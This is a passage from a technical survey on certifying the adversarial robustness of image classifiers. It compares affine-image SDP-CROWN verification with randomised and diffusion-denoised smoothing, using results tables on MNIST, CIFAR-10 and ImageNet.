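SDP-CROWN works much less well on networks without a limit on their Lipschitz constant. Chiu and colleagues (2026) used five networks from earlier work that had only normal or adversarial training. The products of the layers' spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132. With a product of 514 and ρ = 0.25, the resulting bound on the change in a margin is about 180, which is too loose to prove robustness.

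The 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, reduces two sources of looseness. The first, which Chiu and colleagues call geometric loss, arises when the verifier uses a larger set than the neurons can reach. A weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, a layer that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ turns a disc of radius 1 into a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc around this ellipse has a radius of 1.62, which makes it 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. SDP-CROWN can use ellipsoids instead of balls, but only ones aligned with the axes, which fit a tilted shape poorly. The new method uses the tilted ellipsoid itself, represented as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights.

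The other source is functional loss, meaning the linear bound fits the ReLUs badly even over the right set. SDP-CROWN reuses the slopes that α-CROWN computed for a box. The 2026 version optimises the slopes together with the constant.

Keeping the tilted ellipsoid requires checking that a large matrix has no negative eigenvalues, as in the 2020 verifier. Affine-image SDP-CROWN instead requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, a stricter condition that is easier to check. This suits convolutional layers, where most off-diagonal entries are zero because two pixels interact only if they share a convolution window. In the tests on the five networks, Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted ellipsoid only to the first layer.

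The table gives certified accuracy, again with average seconds per image in brackets. "Best earlier" is SDP-CROWN for every network except CNN-A-Adv, where it is BICCOS. All the branch-and-bound methods had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ρ | Clean | Attack | Best earlier | Affine-image | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 98.5% | 98% | 42% (8) | 69% (10) | 86.5% (27) |
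| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 33% (8) | 90.5% (4) | 96.5% (7) |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 80.5% | 75.5% | 34.5% (7) | 51.5% (21) | 61.5% (40) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 70.5% | 63.5% | 13.5% (123) | 39.5% (25) | 49% (49) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 32/255 | 60.5% | 53% | 14.5% (7) | 37.5% (21) | 42% (43) |

The gains over the best earlier verifier range from 17 to 57.5 points. With branch and bound, they range from 27 to 63.5 points. On the nine constrained networks, where a ball already fits well, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points.

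These results also allow a fairly direct comparison of the two routes, because the table's MNIST networks have the same layers as the constrained ConvSmall and its CIFAR-10 networks have the same layers as the constrained CNN-A. Chiu and colleagues do not make this comparison.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network has 96.5% certified accuracy at ρ = 0.25. The constrained network cannot match that at any radius with any verifier, because it classifies only 87.5% of unaltered images correctly. The results are closer on CIFAR-10, where the constrained network reaches 54% certified accuracy at ρ = 24/255 with the new method and branch and bound. CNN-A-Adv reaches 49% at 32/255, and since every proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one, it has at least 49% at 24/255. The constrained network leads by at most five points at that radius, and its clean accuracy is 8.5 points lower.

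So verification after training does well here, but the baseline is weak. Chiu and colleagues built the constrained networks to test a verifier, and researchers who design architectures with a built-in Lipschitz limit might well produce better ones. The ordinary networks are also small, with at most about 215,000 parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a network the size of De Palma's teacher.

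On CNN-A-Adv, Euclidean verification also still leaves more images undecided than per-pixel verification. The share is 14.5% for the Euclidean ball of radius 32/255, compared with 1% when BICCOS verified the same network at a per-pixel radius of 2/255.

### Randomised smoothing

A different approach avoids analysing the weights altogether. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier f, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and defines a new classifier g that returns the class f chooses most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns class A with probability at least p_A on the noisy images, and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns A for every image within the radius

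R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.58. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.32.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Moving the image by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p_A around the original image, the one that returns it least often around the new image is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this worst case, the probability of A falls to

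Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ ),

where |δ| is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as |δ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Nothing in the argument depends on f's architecture or size. It is also tight, because the flat boundary is a possible classifier and g would fail on it just beyond the radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate a lower limit on it from many noisy copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000 per image. The certificate is therefore wrong with some small probability, chosen in advance. The sample size also limits the radius. If the network classifies all 100,000 copies as A and the accepted chance of error is 0.1%, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993, and R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

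Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% of full-resolution ImageNet images at ρ = 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. No other certified defence had been shown to work at that scale at the time. But f has to classify noisy images well, which normally requires training on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this makes it impractical to use a pretrained classifier. Training on noisy images is again done for the sake of a proof, though the loss can be computed without a bound.

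### Putting a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) removed the need to retrain the classifier. It puts a second network in front of the classifier to clean up the noisy image, and trains only that second network. The method can also protect an online vision service that the user cannot modify. But on ImageNet at ρ = 0.5, it certified only 33% of images, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network.

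Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to remove Gaussian noise. They chose the diffusion step whose ratio of noise to image matches σ, and removed all the noise in a single pass. Removing it over many steps, as is usual, made classification less accurate. They suspect each further step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses the same ImageNet models, also found that extra steps systematically lower clean accuracy.

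The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. The middle column shows the best result at each radius among the networks specially trained for smoothing that Carlini and colleagues list.

| ρ | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best specially trained | Diffusion model and pretrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% (65.6%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
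| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but in their table a specially trained network is slightly ahead at 2 and ten points ahead at 3. At small radii they have a large lead, although they trained no networks themselves. Their classifier has 305 million parameters and their diffusion model 552 million, far more than any verifier in the earlier sections can handle.

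On CIFAR-10, smoothing can be compared with certified training at 2/255, one of the usual per-pixel radii. The corners of the 2/255 box are a Euclidean distance of 0.43 from its centre, so a certificate for a ball of radius 0.5 covers the whole box. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier and certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best networks trained with interval bounds reach about the same certified share at 2/255, but only about 80% clean accuracy.

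Much of this advantage comes from data. The smoothed classifier was trained on a large version of ImageNet before CIFAR-10. Without extra data, the best smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 60.4% at a radius of 0.5, with 76.8% clean accuracy. The advantage also does not extend to 8/255, where the ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain the box. Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at a radius of 1.0, about what interval training achieves over the whole 8/255 box.

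Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes on a data-centre graphics card, so the test set would take about 340 hours. De Palma estimated 30 hours for verifying his student network. Once the smoothed classifier is in use, every prediction also needs a vote over noisy copies, and the classifier abstains when the vote is too close.

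### Why the original network remains uncertified

The guarantee applies to g, the vote, and implies almost nothing about the robustness of f. Suppose f gives the right answer everywhere near an image except in a small pocket that the noise hits once in 1,000 tries. Then p_A is 0.999, and g is provably robust up to a radius of 3.1σ, but an attacker can still fool f with an image from inside the pocket. The exception is a two-class linear classifier, for which Cohen and colleagues show that g and f are identical.

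A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, which adds noise to the input, runs the network many times and sometimes abstains. This suits a team that cannot retrain its model but can change how the model is run. It does not help anyone who needs a proof about the original network, or about a property other than the label staying the same within a Euclidean ball, such as the reconstruction property that Dathathri and colleagues proved for their decoder.
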